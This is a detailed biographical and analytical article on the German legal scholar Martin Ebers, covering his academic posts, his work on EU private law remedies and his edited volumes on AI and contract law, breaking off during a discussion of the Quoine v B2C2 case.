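# Martin Ebers: career and work in private law, EU law and the law of artificial intelligence

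## How did Martin Ebers train as a lawyer, and what university posts has he held?

Martin Ebers (born 1970) is a German legal scholar who qualified in private law and EU law in Berlin and now works mainly on the law of artificial intelligence. He is a visiting professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia and Örebro University in Sweden, and president of the Robotics & AI Law Society (RAILS), a German association.

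Ebers trained in how European legislation interacts with national private law, which is the law between private parties, such as contract, liability for harm and insurance. Much of the private law in the EU now comes from European legislation, mainly directives and regulations. A directive sets a result that each member state must turn into national law, so a lawyer advising a buyer in Berlin on a consumer directive also has to read the German Civil Code. A regulation applies directly, without a national statute. This distinction also matters in Ebers's Estonian research, which deals with a regulation that works in part like a directive.

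### Training in Berlin and abroad

German lawyers sit two state examinations, the first at the end of university study and the second after about two years of practical training in courts, public offices and law firms. Passing the second qualifies them to become judges or practising lawyers. Those who want a professorship also complete a doctorate and, traditionally, a habilitation, a post-doctoral qualification usually based on a second major monograph.

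Ebers entered the Free University of Berlin in 1990 and studied law along with philosophy and music history, according to the Robotics & AI Law Society's *Curriculum Vitae* of May 2023. He passed the first state examination in 1995 with the grade "gut", the second-highest on the German scale, which he says only the top 1% reach. Scholarships from two German foundations, including the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, supported his doctoral work from 1996 to 2000. In 2001 he passed the second state examination at the Regional Court in Berlin and received his doctorate, summa cum laude, from the city's Humboldt University.

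Ebers wrote his doctoral thesis on surplus sharing in life insurance. German life insurers base their premiums on cautious assumptions about deaths, investment returns and costs. When results are better than assumed, the insurer builds up a surplus, and policyholders share in it. How much they can claim is a difficult question of private law because part of what they have paid for depends on the insurer's own accounts.

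He next worked as a *wissenschaftlicher Assistent* in Münster, a fixed-term post in which a German academic typically prepares for the habilitation. The author note to his *Rechte, Rechtsbehelfe und Sanktionen im Unionsprivatrecht* (2016) lists this post, along with research and teaching in Barcelona, Budapest and Salamanca, but gives no dates. According to his CV, a European Commission scholarship took him to the universities of Lyon and Barcelona from 2002 to 2006, within a research network called "Uniform Terminology for European Private Law". The network dealt with a practical problem, since a directive exists in every official language of the EU and a Spanish court may not understand a term in the Spanish text as a German court understands its counterpart. A fellowship from the Spanish Ministry of Science followed in 2006 and 2007.

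In 2009 he obtained three Spanish accreditations: *profesor de Universidad privada*, *profesor ayudante doctor* and *profesor contratado doctor*. These make a person eligible for certain contract teaching posts at Spanish universities, but they are not posts themselves, though their names resemble job titles. Ebers lists them under education and lists no later Spanish professorship. He describes himself as a proficient user of Spanish with long experience of teaching in it.

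Humboldt granted him the habilitation in 2016. The University of Mannheim's *Habilitation* page, written for its School of Humanities, defines the qualification as recognition of a "special aptitude for independent research and teaching" in a discipline. It comes with the venia legendi, the right to teach named subjects. The holder may then use the title Privatdozent, which means they are entitled to teach at a faculty without holding a chair there. At Mannheim, a Privatdozent must continue to teach at least two hours a week in term. Details differ between universities, but the title generally comes from the right to teach and does not require a salaried post.

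Ebers earned his habilitation with a book of 1,116 pages on rights, remedies and sanctions in EU private law. His venia legendi covers four fields:

- civil law (*Bürgerliches Recht*);
- European private and economic law;
- private insurance law;
- comparative law.

The fields in the venia legendi that the faculty granted him in 2016 closely match his career up to then. Insurance law goes back to his doctorate, and the European and comparative fields to his years in Lyon and Spain. The list does not include technology law, but a venia legendi does not stop its holder from working on other subjects, and his later posts in IT law rest on work outside the listed fields.

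By then he had already begun working as an interim professor, with posts from 2015 at Leibniz University Hannover and the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), according to the author note. An interim professor (*Vertretungsprofessor*) does the teaching for a chair that is vacant or whose holder is away, and has no claim to the chair afterwards. German universities often fill gaps this way, and it is an ordinary step for a scholar at the end of a habilitation.

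### The tie to Humboldt University

Biographies of Ebers nearly always mention Humboldt, but they describe the connection differently. For the 2019 re:publica, a conference on digital society, the organisers' *Martin Ebers* page introduced him as a "senior lecturer (Privatdozent)". The Robotics & AI Law Society, in a biography that was online in June 2026, calls him a "permanent research fellow" of the law faculty. Örebro University's *Martin Ebers* page calls him a "permanent fellow". An English-speaking reader could take any of these titles to mean a salaried research job.

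*Prof. Dr. Martin Ebers*, a page from the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS) in Bochum, where he was a guest in 2022, gives the clearest account of his position at Humboldt. It describes him as a permanent member of the law faculty by virtue of being a habilitated private lecturer. "Private lecturer" literally translates Privatdozent, so "permanent" refers to his right to teach. None of these biographies lists a chair at Humboldt, and "fellow" is best read as a loose translation of Privatdozent.

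The CV also lists him as co-director of EWeRK, the Institute for Energy and Competition Law in the Public Sector, and links to the institute's page on the Humboldt law faculty's website. It is doubtful whether he still holds that post. The latest evidence that he did is from May 2023, when he listed it among his current positions. The 2026 biographies at RAILS and Örebro don't mention it, but both are only a few lines long, and he may have left it out.

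### Tartu

Estonia runs much of its public administration online, and the University of Tartu built a master's programme in IT law around that strength. In December 2016 the university advertised for someone to lead part of the programme. Its notice, *Professor of Information Technology Law* (2016), described a chair in databases, data processing and privacy. The new professor would assemble a research group, apply for international grants, teach master's and doctoral students, and supervise at least one doctoral thesis to a successful defence. The university required English and recommended a willingness to learn some Estonian.

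The University of Tartu advertised again in 2017. *Professor of Information Technology* again covered databases and privacy but was now open to associate professors as well as full ones, which suggests that the first round had not produced an appointment. A companion notice, *Professor / Associate Professor of Information Technology Law*, covered e-services and IT security. That post could be part-time or full-time, starting on 1 September 2018 or by agreement, with a contract to 30 June 2022 that could be extended. It required at least 128 academic hours of teaching a year and paid €63,750 to €72,460 a year including taxes.

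Ebers became associate professor of IT law at Tartu at roughly the time these posts were advertised, but no document connects him to either advertisement. Neither his CV nor the university's staff lists give a date of appointment. His 2019 re:publica biography lists him at Humboldt and doesn't mention Tartu, but this is weak evidence, since speakers' biographies are short and often old. His CV dates his work on two Estonian research projects from 2019, and by October 2021 he was signing an article as associate professor at Tartu. An appointment around 2019 fits all of this, though 2018 or 2020 would fit nearly as well.

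The larger of the two projects was "Machine learning and AI powered public service delivery" (*MAITT*), in which he led the legal team from 2019 to 2022. Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company, carried it out with the University of Tartu, Tallinn University of Technology and the research company STACC. They set out to build and deploy four trial applications for the Estonian state, in the labour market, fire rescue planning, health care and cybersecurity, and to analyse whether public bodies could legally use such systems. Ebers describes the funder as the Estonian government, while Cybernetica says the money came from both the state budget and the European Regional Development Fund. According to Cybernetica's project page, the partners wanted to know how accurate the systems are, what unintended effects they have, and how civil servants react when software assists them.

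The legal work ended with a book, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning powered public service delivery in Estonia* (Ebers and Tupay, 2023), which Ebers wrote with the Tartu constitutional lawyer Paloma Krõõt Tupay. It covers the state of machine learning in Estonian public services, the legal problems under Estonian and EU law, and policy options for the public sector. In the foreword, Thomas Wischmeyer, a law professor at Bielefeld, argued that the book is useful outside Estonia because its analysis rests mainly on EU law, and that contact with the four trials gave Ebers and Tupay a practical understanding that similar studies lack. Forewords tend to be favourable, but his point about the trials is fair, since few legal studies of public-sector AI have been carried out alongside working systems.

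An earlier article from the same project shows how this research was done. *Is European Data Protection Toxic for Innovative AI?* (Tupay, Ebers and colleagues, 2021) examined how far Estonia could use AI while complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. As a regulation, the GDPR applies directly, but nearly half of its articles contain "opening clauses", which let member states supplement or modify its rules. Two German scholars quoted in the article called it an "atypical hybrid of a regulation and a directive". The leeway mostly benefits public authorities, so the rules for a ministry can differ from those for a company, and a lawyer has to check national law to find them.

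The best example concerns young people out of work. Under the GDPR a person has the right not to be subject to a decision made by automated means alone, but national law may provide exceptions if it includes suitable safeguards. Estonia's Social Welfare Act permits automated processing of data on everyone aged 16 to 26 to find those who are not in employment, education or training, so that municipalities can offer them help. The Act contains no specific safeguards. Estonian legislators thought it enough that a young person could object once the municipality got in touch. If someone declines help, their name and identity code still stay in the database until their 27th birthday. The head of the data protection authority and Estonia's Chancellor of Justice both objected that the state may intrude on private life in this way only when there is a concrete danger to a protected right. Nobody had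 challenged the law in court.

Other difficulties come from the way machine learning works. The GDPR requires an organisation to state a specific purpose when it collects data, but analysts of large datasets often find the purpose afterwards. Estonia's "once-only" principle, under which the state should ask a person for each piece of information only once and then share it between agencies, depends on reusing data in this way. Tupay and colleagues found several exceptions that might cover such reuse, but the wording is so unclear that they could not tell how far a public authority may rely on them. For instance, it is unsettled whether a member state may set aside the GDPR's basic principles altogether or must keep to their substance. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own data protection authority, had already warned that saving time and money does not in itself justify an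 exception.

Consent is also a problem, because people may withdraw it at any time. Further processing must then stop, which is hard to arrange for a system that keeps learning from past data. Correcting an error may mean retraining the system, at considerable cost. According to the paper, however, retraining is required only where the learned pattern allows someone to identify the person, which it typically does not.

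Estonia had no statute on AI. A government task force concluded in 2019 that none was needed. The Ministry of Justice disagreed in 2020, arguing that existing law did not protect fundamental rights well enough. The Ministry of Economic Affairs preferred to amend individual laws. The Ministry of Justice then paused its plan to wait for the European Commission's proposal for an AI regulation.

The paper gives a qualified no to the question of whether European data protection is toxic for AI. It accepts that complex rules and the risk of liability may slow development in Europe, and even that democracies which fall behind non-democratic states could face threats to their security. But it rejects the conclusion that data protection should be abandoned because it "inhibits innovation", and points out that the GDPR has served as a model for Canada and California. It recommends reviewing the rules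 regularly, amending them where necessary, and providing better official guidance.

The article's legal analysis is careful, and its Estonian material is hard to find elsewhere in English. Its claim about innovation is weaker, since it surveys legal texts and describes no Estonian project that stopped or slowed down because of the GDPR. Readers also can't tell how much of the argument is Ebers's own. The article has four authors, with Tupay listed first, and its criticism of the youth database draws on an earlier article of hers.

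The University of Tartu lists Ebers as Visiting Professor of Information Technology Law with a 0.5 post, both on its *Martin Ebers* page, in a copy of September 2024, and in its *School of Law* staff list, as of June 2026. Almost every biography gives a different rank. He signed the 2021 article as associate professor and used the same title in his CV of May 2023, and RAILS still had "Associate Professor" in June 2026. CAIS and Örebro give his title as "Professor of IT Law", as did Singapore Management University's *Martin EBERS* page in January 2026. The Science Media Center's *Prof. Dr. Martin Ebers* entry, written for German journalists, has the German equivalent.

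The University of Tartu's list is the best source for Ebers's present position, and it gives him as a half-time visiting professor. His older title, associate professor, was probably correct at the time, since a journal byline and his own CV agree on it. If so, the change came between May 2023 and September 2024, and RAILS has not updated its page. "Professor" without any qualifier is harder to justify. CAIS used it during his stay in 2022, when his CV lists him as an associate professor, and for his present post it leaves out that he is visiting and half-time. Translation may be part of the explanation, since German speakers address people of several ranks as "Professor". On this evidence, Ebers does not hold a full chair at Tartu.

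### Örebro and shorter visits

Ebers is a visiting professor in the School of Behavioural, Social and Legal Sciences at Örebro University in central Sweden. The post is linked to a research grant from WASP-HS, a Wallenberg-funded Swedish programme on the human and social side of AI. Ebers says the project's budget is one million euros.

The project studies rules for AI that private bodies write, such as the technical norms that standards organisations draft for AI systems and the terms of service that platforms set to decide what users may post. On Örebro University's *Private Rule Making and European Governance of AI & Robotics* page, the team said it was worried that private bodies hold too much power, with little democratic control and few ways to get a court to review the result. One part of the project deals with standardisation and certification. The other examines what procedural protection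 human rights law offers people whose posts an automated system removes. The project is far removed from life assurance, but its second part is related to Ebers's years of work on what people can do when somebody breaches their rights.

The grant's start date is uncertain. In his CV, Ebers dates both the guest professorship and the project "since 2019", but Örebro University says he received a five-year grant in 2022. Singapore Management University also gives 2022, but in nearly the same words, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation. The host university is the better authority on its own grant, and by its date the money would last until about 2027. Ebers may have had an earlier connection with Örebro that explains the date in his CV, but neither account confirms this.

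He has also held several non-permanent posts. His Robotics & AI Law Society CV lists him as a visiting professor at the University of Turin since 2019, but does not show whether that arrangement continued after 2023. It also lists a fellowship at KU Leuven in May 2022. From 2019 he led research at the Technical University of Munich on the law of "geriatronics", meaning robots that help older people. He lists a guest professorship at CAIS for 2022, though the centre gives his title as "Guest Scientist".

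### Current roles

The dates are those of the latest evidence for each role.

- **University of Tartu:** Visiting Professor of Information Technology Law, half-time (University of Tartu, June 2026).
- **Örebro University:** visiting professor (Örebro University, October 2026).
- **Humboldt University of Berlin:** Privatdozent, without a chair; listed as "permanent research fellow" (Robotics & AI Law Society, June 2026).
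- **RAILS:** president (Örebro University, October 2026).
- ***Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*:** editor-in-chief since 2024 (Singapore Management University, January 2026).

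## What did he contribute to private law and EU law before he wrote about AI?

Before he wrote about AI, Ebers worked mainly on a gap in EU private law. EU legislation often requires a business to do something, such as tell a customer about a right to cancel, but doesn't specify what the customer can claim if the business doesn't do it. He edited two volumes on European contract and consumer law, in 2003 and 2008, and then wrote about this gap in his 2016 habilitation book.

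### The acquis method

By the end of the 1990s the EU had directives on doorstep sales, package holidays, unfair contract terms and several other consumer transactions. Each had its own definitions and deadlines. Many scholars wanted a more coherent European contract law but disagreed about which sources to derive it from.

One group, led by the Danish lawyer Ole Lando, had been comparing national laws since the 1980s. It looked for solutions that most European countries share and wrote them up as the Principles of European Contract Law. The acquis method starts instead from EU law already in force, known as the acquis. Its users collect the treaty provisions, directives and judgments on contracts, look for recurring ideas, note contradictions, and try to state general principles.

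Scholars from almost every member state formed the Acquis Group to do this work. Reiner Schulze, Martin Ebers and Hans Christoph Grigoleit (2003) published its first results in *Informationspflichten und Vertragsschluss im Acquis communautaire*. The volume covers information duties and the formation of contracts, and came out of a conference in Trier in January 2003. Ebers was then an assistant in Münster, where Schulze was a professor.

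Schulze defended the method in his introduction. He argued that EU law is a legal order of its own, so judges and legislators who develop it should look first at what it already contains. In his view, national solutions shouldn't automatically take priority, because national legislators write contract law for an economy that is already integrated, while EU contract law has to help integrate one. He also doubted that comparison would yield precise rules. Lando's principles were closer to northern and central European traditions, and a rival draft from Pavia to Italian and French law. Still, he thought comparison and the acquis-based method complemented each other, and he would have used the UN convention on international sales to fill gaps in the acquis.

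The timing helped, because in February 2003 the European Commission had published an action plan for a more coherent contract law. The plan proposed a "common frame of reference" of shared principles and terms. The Commission wanted academics to prepare it and named research on the acquis as one of the sources.

Ebers's own 20-page chapter covers duties to inform and advise customers of financial services. Its subtitle refers to "general and special legal principles", and telling the two apart is the central problem of the acquis method. For example, a duty in an insurance directive may express an idea that holds for all financial contracts, or it may make sense only for insurance. The volume ends with three chapters on remedies for breach of information duties, a subject that takes up much of Ebers's later habilitation book.

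The method's sharpest critic was one of his co-editors. In *Acquis Principles*, Grigoleit and Tomasic (2012) examined the model rules that the Acquis Group went on to publish. They objected above all to Article 2:201, which requires each party to give the other any information about the goods or services that the other can reasonably expect. The drafters derived this duty from the Consumer Sales Directive, which defines when goods conform to the contract and takes the seller's statements into account. The directive protects consumers who buy from businesses, but Article 2:201 also covers contracts between two companies or two private individuals. The drafters justified this extension by citing a similar definition of conformity in the UN sales convention.

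Grigoleit and Tomasic thought that the rule blurred the difference between breaking a contractual promise and misleading someone before the contract. They also thought it made full disclosure the norm, whereas a free market normally expects customers to look after themselves, and that the duty was so vague that a party who regretted a bargain could use it to attack the bargain. They complained more generally that the group had collected and extended the EU's rules without asking whether those rules were any good.

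The criticism of Article 2:201 is convincing. A definition of conformity determines what a seller must deliver, but it doesn't follow that the seller must volunteer information. The objection to the method itself is weaker. From 2007 the group separated rules it considered fit for all contracts from rules for particular situations, so it had seen the problem, even if it sometimes misclassified a rule. Grigoleit and Tomasic themselves valued the principles as the first code to make all the EU's contract rules easily accessible. Their criticism also concerns the later model rules, not Ebers's 2003 chapter.

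### The Consumer Law Compendium

To generalise from EU directives, scholars also need to know how the member states have implemented them. The European Commission paid the University of Bielefeld to study this, and Schulte-Nölke, Twigg-Flesner and Ebers edited the resulting *EC Consumer Law Compendium* (2008). Hans Schulte-Nölke also coordinated the Acquis Group.

The study compares how 25 member states transposed eight directives, which cover doorstep selling, package travel, unfair contract terms, timeshare, distance selling, price indication, injunctions and consumer sales. The first part describes each country under much the same headings, including the law before transposition, the legislative technique, whether the country met the deadline, and possible infringements of EU law. The second part covers the directives one by one. The last two parts examine whether the directives share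 common structures, and they recommend reforms.

Schulte-Nölke and colleagues found that the national laws differed substantially because most directives set only a minimum level of consumer protection, which countries could exceed, and many included optional provisions. Even the definition of a consumer varied. Some countries extended it to businesspeople making a contract outside their usual trade, and some to certain legal persons.

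The differences in sanctions matter most for Ebers's later work. A distance seller who withheld information required by European law could face quite different consequences depending on the country, including a longer withdrawal period, injunctions, damages claims by competitors, and criminal or administrative fines.

The editors recommended common definitions and a single "horizontal" measure to restructure the consumer directives. In October 2008 the Commission proposed a directive to replace four of the eight. The version adopted in 2011 replaced only two, on doorstep and distance selling, and gave consumers 14 days to withdraw from either kind of contract. It is hard to tell how much the Compendium contributed, since the Commission was already reviewing consumer law when it ordered the study. But the European Commission (2008) did draw on it in a report on the Injunctions Directive.

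Ebers's own contribution to these findings is also hard to identify, because he was one of three editors and the project had co-authors, a database team and correspondents in the member states. The Compendium is good evidence that he knew the national laws in detail, but weaker evidence of his own views.

### Rights without remedies

In his habilitation book, *Rechte, Rechtsbehelfe und Sanktionen im Unionsprivatrecht*, Ebers argues that most EU norms don't clearly indicate whether they confer rights and remedies, or how member states should enforce them. Meanwhile, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has gradually recognised unwritten rights and shaped the consequences of breach. Ebers sets out his own general theory of what the Court had been doing and tests it on the EU's fundamental freedoms, competition law, state aid, anti-discrimination law and consumer law.

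The Doorstep Selling Directive of 1985 illustrates the problem. A trader had to inform the consumer in writing of the right to cancel. If the trader didn't, member states had to provide "appropriate consumer protection measures", which the directive did not define. In *Heininger* (2001), a German couple who had borrowed money to buy a flat wanted to cancel the loan years later. The bank had never told them that they could. The Court held that Germany could not cut off their right after one year. But cancelling such a loan could leave the borrower worse off, since the borrower had to repay the money at once and still owned an overpriced flat. In *Schulte* and *Crailsheimer Volksbank* (2005), the Court therefore required national law to protect uninformed consumers from investment risks that they could have avoided if the bank had informed them. The Court had thus turned the directive's vague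 phrase into something close to a damages claim. Ebers examines whether the same reasoning should apply to information duties in general.

His theory separates rights, remedies and procedure. A right is a position that the law protects, such as the consumer's right to cancel. A remedy is what a person can obtain when someone breaches that right, for instance damages or an injunction. Procedure covers how the person obtains the remedy, including time limits and the burden of proof.

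European legal systems distinguish rights from remedies in different ways. German lawyers, following the nineteenth-century jurist Bernhard Windscheid, think of a claim as something a person has before any lawsuit begins. English law grew out of fixed forms of action, so lawyers asked first what a court would grant and inferred the right from that. A directive that refers to "rights" or "remedies" can therefore mean different things to a German and an English judge. Ebers gives the EU terms their own meaning. EU law determines whether the right exists, and member states keep some freedom in how they fit it into their own systems.

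He also distinguishes having a right from direct effect, which allows a person to rely on an EU rule in a national court without a national statute. In *Francovich* (1991), for example, Italy had failed to transpose a directive that guaranteed unpaid wages when an employer became insolvent. The workers could not enforce the guarantee directly, because the directive left each state to decide which institution would pay. The Court nevertheless found that the directive was meant to give them rights, and held that Italy had to compensate them for not transposing it.

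### When does an EU rule give someone a right?

German law has a traditional answer to this question, the protective-norm theory (*Schutznormtheorie*). A person can sue over the breach of a statutory rule only if the rule aims to protect individuals like them, and not just the public at large. Ebers asks whether EU law should part with this theory, and develops criteria that are more generous to claimants:

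- The rule must be binding, sufficiently definite and unconditional, and it must be possible to identify who owes the duty.
- It must protect an interest that people can hold as individuals. It may serve the general interest as well.
- The claimant must actually be affected in that interest, since EU law does not let just anyone sue over a breach.
- For purely financial loss, the purpose of the rule helps to determine how far the protection reaches.

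On this view, it doesn't matter that a public authority already enforces the rule. In *Muñoz* (2002), for example, a grower complained that a rival in Britain was selling grapes under the wrong variety names, contrary to an EU regulation on quality standards. The regulation left enforcement to public inspectors and gave competitors no claim. The Court held that a competitor must be able to bring civil proceedings, because this would make the standards more effective. Ebers later faced the same question about the AI Act.

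*Peter Paul* (2004) is harder to fit to Ebers's criteria. Savers who had lost money when a German bank failed argued that the authorities had supervised it badly. The EU's banking directives list depositor protection among their aims, but the Court held that they gave savers no right to proper supervision. A protective aim therefore does not always create a right, and a judge applying Ebers's criteria must still decide which interests the legislator meant people to be able to defend in court.

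### Effectiveness and equivalence

Enforcing a right requires a remedy and a procedure, which mostly come from national law. *The civil procedural enforcement of EU law*, the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft's description of a research project that ran from 2018 to 2024, notes that the EU has largely left civil procedure unharmonised, even for claims based on EU law.

The Court limits member states' freedom by two requirements, equivalence and effectiveness, which go back to its judgments in *Rewe* and *Comet* (1976). Equivalence means that a state may not treat a claim under EU law less favourably than a similar claim under national law. If people have three years to bring the national claim, a one-year limit for the EU claim would need a good explanation. Effectiveness means that national rules may not make it practically impossible or excessively difficult to exercise a right under EU law.

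Equivalence alone would achieve little where national law is equally bad for everyone. In *von Colson* (1984), a German prison had rejected two women for jobs because of their sex. German law seemed to entitle them only to the expenses of applying, which for Sabine von Colson were 7.20 marks for travel. The Court held that a state that chooses compensation as its sanction must make it adequate and a real deterrent.

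Ebers reads effectiveness as a minimum standard. A state may generally choose between civil, administrative and criminal sanctions, or combine them. To judge whether the choice is good enough, he compares public and private enforcement by who has the information, how likely a sanction is, and who can set it at the right level. An authority can search offices, for example, but a competitor often notices a breach first. He treats each system as a backup for when the other fails.

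### *Courage v Crehan*

The leading case comes from competition law. In 1991 Bernard Crehan took 20-year leases on two English pubs. The leases required him to buy most of his beer from the brewer Courage at its list prices. When Courage sued him for about £15,000 in unpaid deliveries, he replied that this "beer tie" broke the EU's ban on anti-competitive agreements. He also claimed damages, because Courage was selling the same beer to independent pubs for much less.

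The Treaty made agreements of this kind void, which could free Crehan from the tie in future, but it contained no rule on damages for the harm already done. Under English law, a party to an illegal agreement could not claim damages from the other party, and Crehan had signed the leases. The Court of Appeal asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required a different result.

In 2001 the Court held that the ban applies directly between private parties, so individuals have a right to rely on it, even if they are party to the agreement. On the remedy, it held that the ban would lose some of its force if people could not claim damages for loss caused by a breach. Such claims also discourage companies from making secret agreements. An absolute bar like the English one was therefore incompatible with EU law.

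National law still governed the details of the claim, subject to the principles of equivalence and effectiveness. It could prevent unjust enrichment and bar claims by anyone who bore significant responsibility for the restriction of competition. In assessing that responsibility, a court had to consider bargaining power, since a small tenant might have had no real chance to negotiate. Ebers calls the resulting claim "hybrid" because it is based on EU law but takes much of its content from national law.

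The Court of Appeal awarded Crehan about £131,000 in 2004, but the House of Lords overturned the award in 2006 because the trial judge had found that the beer ties did not shut competitors out of the market. The principle had more success. In *Manfredi* (2006), the Court of Justice confirmed that victims can recover lost profit and interest as well as actual loss, and in 2014 the EU adopted a directive on damages for breaches of competition law.

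### Do such claims distort private law?

Ebers takes seriously an objection to the reasoning in *Courage*. Private law traditionally settles disputes between people who pursue their own interests, and damages compensate for a loss. If a court grants damages because they deter cartels, it uses the claimant to serve public policy, and compensation may become more punitive. Judges also create liability that no legislature voted for, and they may give too little weight to the defendant's interests.

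Ebers accepts that private claims can serve public ends, but he separates two ideas that the Court often treats together. *Effet utile* is the aim of giving EU rules their full practical effect. Effective legal protection belongs to the individual and protects defendants too. The two can conflict, for instance when a state recovers an unlawful subsidy. Recovery gives effect to EU law, but the company may have relied on the money in good faith.

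This separation gives him grounds for limiting private claims. In his view, deterrence should work through prevention rather than retribution, and general principles of law such as legal certainty limit what can be required for the sake of effectiveness. The ban on abuse of rights also sets a limit, which he discusses in relation to people who apply for jobs only to collect compensation for discrimination.

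The distinction can also favour claimants. The 2014 directive forbids courts to order the disclosure of statements that cartel members made to an authority in return for leniency. This encourages cartel members to confess, which helps public enforcement, but it deprives victims of some of the best evidence. Before the directive, the Court had wanted national judges to weigh these interests case by case. Ebers considers the directive's protection incompatible with the EU treaties, so he was willing to put victims' claims ahead of the authorities' interest in obtaining confessions.

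His answer works well for competition law, where victims often lose enough to have a reason to sue. It answers the complaint about judge-made liability less fully, because the Court still largely decides how far effectiveness goes. Private claims also do little when a trader takes a few euros from each of many customers, since hardly anyone sues over such a sum. Ebers recognised this and found German law deficient on the point. The EU has since moved in his direction with a 2020 directive that requires member states to allow collective actions for compensation.

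Changes in the law have also made some of his findings out of date. He concluded that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive did not oblige member states to give individual consumers a remedy. That was correct in 2016, but a 2019 amendment introduced such an obligation.

In 2018 Ebers published a three-page summary of the book in the *Archiv für die civilistische Praxis*, a leading German private law journal. Christian Heinze reviewed the book there in 2021. Heinze knew the subject well, having examined in *Schadensersatz im Unionsprivatrecht* (2017) what happens to a damages claim when the underlying right comes from EU law. But he was not a detached reviewer, since he had edited a handbook on AI and robotics law with Ebers and two others in 2020, according to his list of publications (*Schriftenverzeichnis*, 2022).

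## How did he turn to technology law, and what do his edited volumes cover?

Ebers turned to technology law in 2017, the year after his habilitation, when he and seven others founded RAILS. He has since done much of his work on the subject as an editor. From 2020 to 2025 he edited or co-edited nine volumes on technology law, and in 2024 he became an editor-in-chief of a new journal.

### RAILS and his consulting work

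According to RAILS, its founders first met in Berlin in early 2017 and set up the association that August, with its headquarters in Hannover. Seven were lawyers: Ebers, Jan Eichelberger, Christian Heinze, Tina Krügel, Hans-Peter Schwintowski, Björn Steinrötter and Artur-Axel Wandtke. The eighth was Sami Haddadin, a robotics engineer.

The timing suggests why Ebers, a specialist in liability and insurance law, took up robots. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose civil liability rules for robots and to consider giving the most advanced ones the legal status of "electronic persons". Both were questions of European private law, and few private lawyers had worked on them. That year Ebers also had a project on AI with the Volkswagen Foundation, a large German research funder.

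RAILS aims to develop recommendations for the law on AI and robotics. Its members want rules that make technical development easier, prevent discrimination, ensure transparency, protect democratic principles and give everyone involved an adequate share of the economic gains. These aims can conflict, and RAILS doesn't rank them. For example, a duty to explain an algorithm requires its developer to spend time and money. RAILS describes itself as "not being an obstacle, but rather a pioneer", which puts it closer to supporters of innovation than to critics of the industry.

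The association holds conferences and webinars and gives an award for student papers. Most members of its board of trustees are professors. RAILS lists the commercial law firms Hengeler Mueller, Taylor Wessing and Baker McKenzie as its advisory board. RAILS also sits on the advisory board of KoBo34, a German research project on assistance robots for older people.

Ebers has worked as a legal consultant for many years. According to RAILS, he advises legal technology companies and organises the association's "Tech & Law Camps". Legal technology, or legal tech, is software that does or supports lawyers' work, such as a program that drafts a lease. The companies that sell it have a direct financial interest in who may give legal advice, a subject Ebers writes about. He discloses the advisory work in his biographies, and it probably gives him a better idea of the products than most academics have.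 But neither RAILS nor Singapore Management University, which also mentions the work, names the companies. This is relevant when he writes about regulating the industry.

### *Algorithms and Law* (2020)

Ebers edited *Algorithms and Law*, his first English-language volume on the subject, with Susana Navas, a professor of private law in Barcelona and a RAILS trustee. The book examines how far existing law can deal with machines that take over human decisions, given that legislators wrote most of it without such machines in mind. The Estonian project on AI in public services partly funded the book.

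The ten chapters begin with general topics and then turn to specific ones. Haddadin and Dennis Knobbe explain the technology, and Ebers and the administrative lawyer Mario Martini survey the legal problems. The other chapters each cover one field, including automated decisions under the GDPR, liability for robots, high-frequency trading, copyright and the law on data.

Ebers's own chapter, "Regulating AI and Robotics", is about 60 pages long. It begins with four features of AI systems that cause trouble for lawyers:

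- They are complex and connected to other systems, so it is hard to trace a failure to one component or one company.
- They rely on correlation instead of causation. A lender's program may find that people who shop at a certain store repay less often, without anyone knowing why.
- They act with some autonomy, so their behaviour may surprise the people who built them.
- They are often "black boxes", whose results nobody can fully explain, although the law often requires reasons for a decision.

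He then discusses the fields of law where these features matter. One example is algorithmic collusion, which connects to his earlier work on competition law. If two sellers' pricing programs each learn from the market that high prices are profitable, customers lose as much as they would from a cartel, but there may be no agreement for an authority to punish. Other sections cover consumer manipulation, product liability, and whether robots should have their own legal status.

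Ebers concludes that policymakers should avoid premature rules that hold back innovation. In his view, legislators should examine the need for new rules separately for each sector and application, according to the risks and interests involved. He made this argument before the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, a single law for nearly all sectors.

This conclusion is in some tension with the start of the chapter. Opacity and autonomy cause difficulties in medicine, lending and policing, which could equally support a general law. Martini, in the next chapter, is more willing to intervene. He proposes preventive rules, risk management during use, legal protection after harm has occurred, and a code of responsibility that companies would publicly commit to. The editors therefore did not require contributors to share Ebers's caution about regulation.

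Francisco de Elizalde, of IE University in Madrid, reviewed the volume for the journal *Prometheus*. He wrote that the arrival of AI had set off a debate about electronic personality and entirely new legal frameworks, but that lawyers had since come to assume existing law could cope if legislators adapted it. His review, *Martin Ebers and Susana Navas (eds) Algorithms and Law* (2022), calls the book "an important milestone in this direction". He thought the first three chapters could have formed a separate part because they are introductory, though he found them "rich in appealing questions". Navas's case for copyright in works made by autonomous systems convinced him.

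The criticism of the structure is fair but minor. De Elizalde now sits on the editorial board of Ebers's journal, but he wrote the review two years before the journal began, so the connection gives little reason to discount his praise.

### *Contracting and Contract Law in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022)

For his next English volume, Ebers returned to contracts, the subject of the books he edited in 2003 and 2008. He edited it with Cristina Poncibò of the University of Turin and Mimi Zou, now at the University of New South Wales. *Contracting and Contract Law in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, Poncibò and Zou, 2022) examines how AI affects the making and performance of contracts, and which legal, political and technical responses are feasible. The 328-page book covers the EU, Italy, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and China.

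The editors follow the life of a contract, from its formation through drafting and performance to disputes. The first part is on "formation of contract, autonomy and consent", and its opening chapters are listed in the British Library's record of the book. The computer scientist Luigi Portinale explains AI, Ebers introduces the legal questions, and Zou writes about AI combined with smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. Zou's title refers to "hyper-autonomous contracting systems", in which software could both decide to make a deal and carry it out, leaving no obvious moment for a person to step in.

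A case from Singapore shows why consent is difficult here. In 2017 a trading program on a cryptocurrency exchange sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price, after a fault cut off the exchange's price data. The exchange, Quoine, cancelled the trades, but in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) the Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to cancel them. Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that the seller must have known it. But only programs had taken part in the trades, so the majority asked what the seller's programmer had known when writing the software.

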